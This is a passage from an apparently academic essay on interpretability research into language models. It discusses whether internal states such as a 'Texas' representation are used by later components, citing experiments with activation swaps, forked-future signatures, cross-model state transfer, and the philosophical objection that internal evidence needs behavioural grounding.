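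The lens also showed "Texas" at the last token of the question from about layer 23, just before "Austin" appeared there. The model didn't use this second copy to find the capital. Swapping the state there produced the new capital at most 8% of the time for American questions and 22% for the others. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the copy at all, which is a little too strong, because the swap did affect the output on the Dallas question, where it made the model answer "California".

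The lens can also be misleading in other ways. For cities outside America, swapping the country at the city's token changed the capital in 98% of cases. Yet in the lens's output at the last token, the capital usually became readable no later than the country, as if the model had memorised the link between the city and the capital. The lens also worked poorly for words with many senses. For example, "flat" didn't show up early enough for a useful swap, although copying the whole vector showed that the information was there.

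Other researchers have used the Dallas question with different models. *ADAG* (2026) reports that steering a group of components labelled "Dallas Texas" in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the probability of "Austin" to 53%, compared with about 96% when steering groups that had little effect. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model output "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93%, as though it had done only the first step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes similar experiments in Gemma 2 that swap one state for another. It counts a swap as a success if at least one of several versions of the question gives the new capital, which is a generous test.

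### One state for many later uses

A single question about capitals can't show that a state serves many tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, addresses this. It reports that verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words, are available to processes across the model. Gurnee and colleagues liken this to the global workspace in a well-known theory of consciousness, a small shared state through which specialised processes in the brain pass information to one another.

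In the Gemma experiment, the lens picks out the direction for Texas because that direction tends to make a model say "Texas". Changing the model's internal state along that direction also changed which capital it named, even though it never named the U.S. state. So a direction that leads to a word in one context can supply a fact used in a different calculation elsewhere.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, note that wide availability of content doesn't show that different processes use the same state, because each process might have a private copy. The question about Dallas illustrates the problem, since "Texas" was readable in two places and the model used only one of them to find the capital.

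The researchers' test uses what they call forked futures. They record the model's internal state after it reads a text, before anyone chooses what to ask next, and then continue the same text in many ways. Suppose one text says that x is 3 and y is 5, and another says that x is 3 and y is 8. If we ask for x, the answer is 3 for both texts. But if the next instruction is to copy y into x, the answers will be 5 and 8, so a state that supports only the answer 3 isn't enough.

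If h is the recorded state and σ_k(h) is the model's distribution of responses after operation k, the state's signature is

Σ(h) = {σ_k(h) : k is one of the operations}.

The researchers compared four ways a model might organise this information: one compact code used by all the operations, a separate code for each operation, a mixture of shared and private codes, or information spread over many components with no common bottleneck. For each arrangement, they measured the length of the description needed to predict new responses, including a penalty for the arrangement's complexity.

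The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, with 3,020 test texts about relations between things, the state of simple programs, and logical proofs. In both models, the shared code had the shortest description. Its advantage over the next best, a private code for each operation, was 0.216 nats in Qwen and 0.294 nats in Llama (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

This advantage comes almost entirely from the shared code's brevity, since it is only slightly more accurate. In Qwen, the average error in predicting the responses was 0.341 for the shared code and 0.343 for the private ones. A simpler description can be more useful to researchers without being a better account of how the model works, so the interventions are more persuasive than this comparison.

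Ma and colleagues moved the shared code from one text to another and found that the model's later answers changed as intended in 91% of cases, compared with 72% when they moved private codes. They also blocked the paths along which the shared code seemed to travel. If Δ is the code's effect on the answer and Δ_b is what remains after the block, the proportion that passes through the blocked paths is

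(Δ − Δ_b)/Δ.

This was 0.749 for the paths in question and 0.150 for comparable paths that the method had not picked out.

To check whether their method would find a shared code where there was none, the researchers tried it on 16 small transformers they had built with known arrangements. It identified 14 correctly. Of the 12 without a purely shared code, it wrongly classified one as shared, an error rate of 8.3%, which is above the 5% limit the researchers had set.

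The study comes closest to meeting the criterion that the same state should serve many tasks, and its results also support a common cause for many responses. The evidence covers only artificial puzzles and the operations that the researchers chose. They found no significant difference in performance between their shared code and the space of directions that the Jacobian lens picks out. This fits the idea that the states a model can put into words are also the ones that many of its operations use, but two methods can perform equally well without finding exactly the same states.

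### Moving a state into another model

If a later component uses content, it should be able to respond to the same content in a different vehicle. Cárdenas Piepereit (August 2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested this across models, which have different activation spaces, by training small networks to convert the states of one model into states of another.

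The conversion itself worked fairly well between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The converter was given a state that one model had formed while reading a question. For all three pairs of models, its output was closer to the second model's own state for that question than to its states for 19 other questions in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Converting Qwen's states for FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture, did no better than chance.

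The next test was whether a converted state would affect what the second model wrote. The second model received only the prompt "Answer:", with the converted state inserted halfway through its layers, and wrote up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the model's representation of this text was closer to its representation of the original question than to those of the other 19 questions. With Qwen as the source and Phi-3 as the receiver, 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) succeeded, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. The p-value was 0.047 after correction for multiple tests. Neither pair with Mistral as the receiver showed an effect.

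Most of the successful trials still didn't produce the right answer. A state from the question "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle. One from a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led it to write about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle had a causal effect in the second model but that its content diverged from the original.

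Another description fits these examples. The converter produced a new vector in Phi-3's own activation space, so it changed the vehicle. Some of the content, such as "a calculation" or "how many of something an object has", may have survived, but the details were lost. On either description, the receiving model doesn't meet the criterion for this kind of transfer, because a consumer of the original content should have written "81" or "two". Llama-2-7b did much better with "child", but in that case the state stayed in the model that had learned to use it.

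The evidence is also weak, because each pair had only 30 trials and the effect appeared in only one pair. The author discloses that AI agents ran the experiments, did the statistics and drafted the text. However, the success criteria were fixed in advance, and the paper reports the failures.

### The objection that internal evidence is too fragile

Many of these experiments use short prompts of one or two kinds and keep only the questions the model answers correctly. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research on the insides of models is too fragile to support conclusions about beliefs, desires or intentions unless we anchor it in studies of behaviour across many contexts.

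Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Acceptance can change with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on the evidence, so we tell them apart by watching what someone does when the stakes change and when the evidence changes. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones can't tell belief from acceptance. It may not even be detecting truth, because a state that tracks what experts widely believe would give nearly the same results.

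Friedman and Duede make a similar point about an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. Before the model writes a line, it has internal states for possible last words. Williams has argued that these states fall short of intentions, partly because a word the model doesn't end up using can still influence how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also plan with an alternative in mind and let it affect how they carry out the first plan. They think we would have to see the model in more varied circumstances to know whether this influence counts against the states being intentions.

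They compare this research to studying a single ostrich feather, which would not lead anyone to discover flight. They propose treating conversation as the natural environment of language models. Researchers would vary the prompts, the tools a model can use, how much of the earlier conversation it can access, and its training.

This would be a good objection if Steele and colleagues concluded from their value slot that a model has beliefs, but they don't. The objection has less force against the claim that a component uses content, for two reasons. First, the experiments already measure behaviour, since each swap is judged a success or a failure by what the model writes next. Second, behaviour alone often can't distinguish a consumer from a router. Llama-2-7b copied ordinary English words equally well with either set of heads disabled, so nobody could have learned from its normal copying that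 it had two ways to copy.

The objection is stronger when we ask which content a component uses. The swap from Texas to California changed the capital, but Texas also has a governor, a largest city and a border with Oklahoma. If the same swap changed the answers to questions about all of these, we would have much better evidence that the internal state represents Texas, rather than just whatever leads to "Austin". This experiment would intervene inside the model and also vary its circumstances, as the forked futures do on a smaller scale. Friedman and Duede could welcome it, because they accept that work on internal mechanisms is worth doing and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation.

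### Where the experiments get their standard

Even an experiment with thousands of varied questions would not settle where the semantic standard for correct answers comes from. Zahedi and colleagues counted "Sacramento" as the capital of California because English speakers use the two names that way. As with "Paris" and "Rome", if that usage changed, we would call different answers correct, but Gemma would still print the same text after a swap.

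The swaps also can't show that content depends on training or on users' purposes. A network that had Gemma's weights by chance would respond to every swap exactly as Gemma does, and so would a copy of Gemma that people used for a different purpose.

The experiment on ordering IDs shows only that a state that encodes "first" leads the model to the first drink in the story. If coffee is the second drink in the story, that state seems wrong whatever anyone uses the word "coffee" for, so the ordering IDs might look like an exception. But to say that the state should have led to the second drink, we have to assume that the model's job is to answer the question about Carla. That assumption could come from the model's training, from its users or from the way the rest of the network works.

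A better experiment of the same type would not help either. To compare the rival accounts directly, researchers would have to change a network's history, its users' purposes or the conventions of its language without changing its weights, activations or inputs. Every measurement of the network would then give the same result as before.
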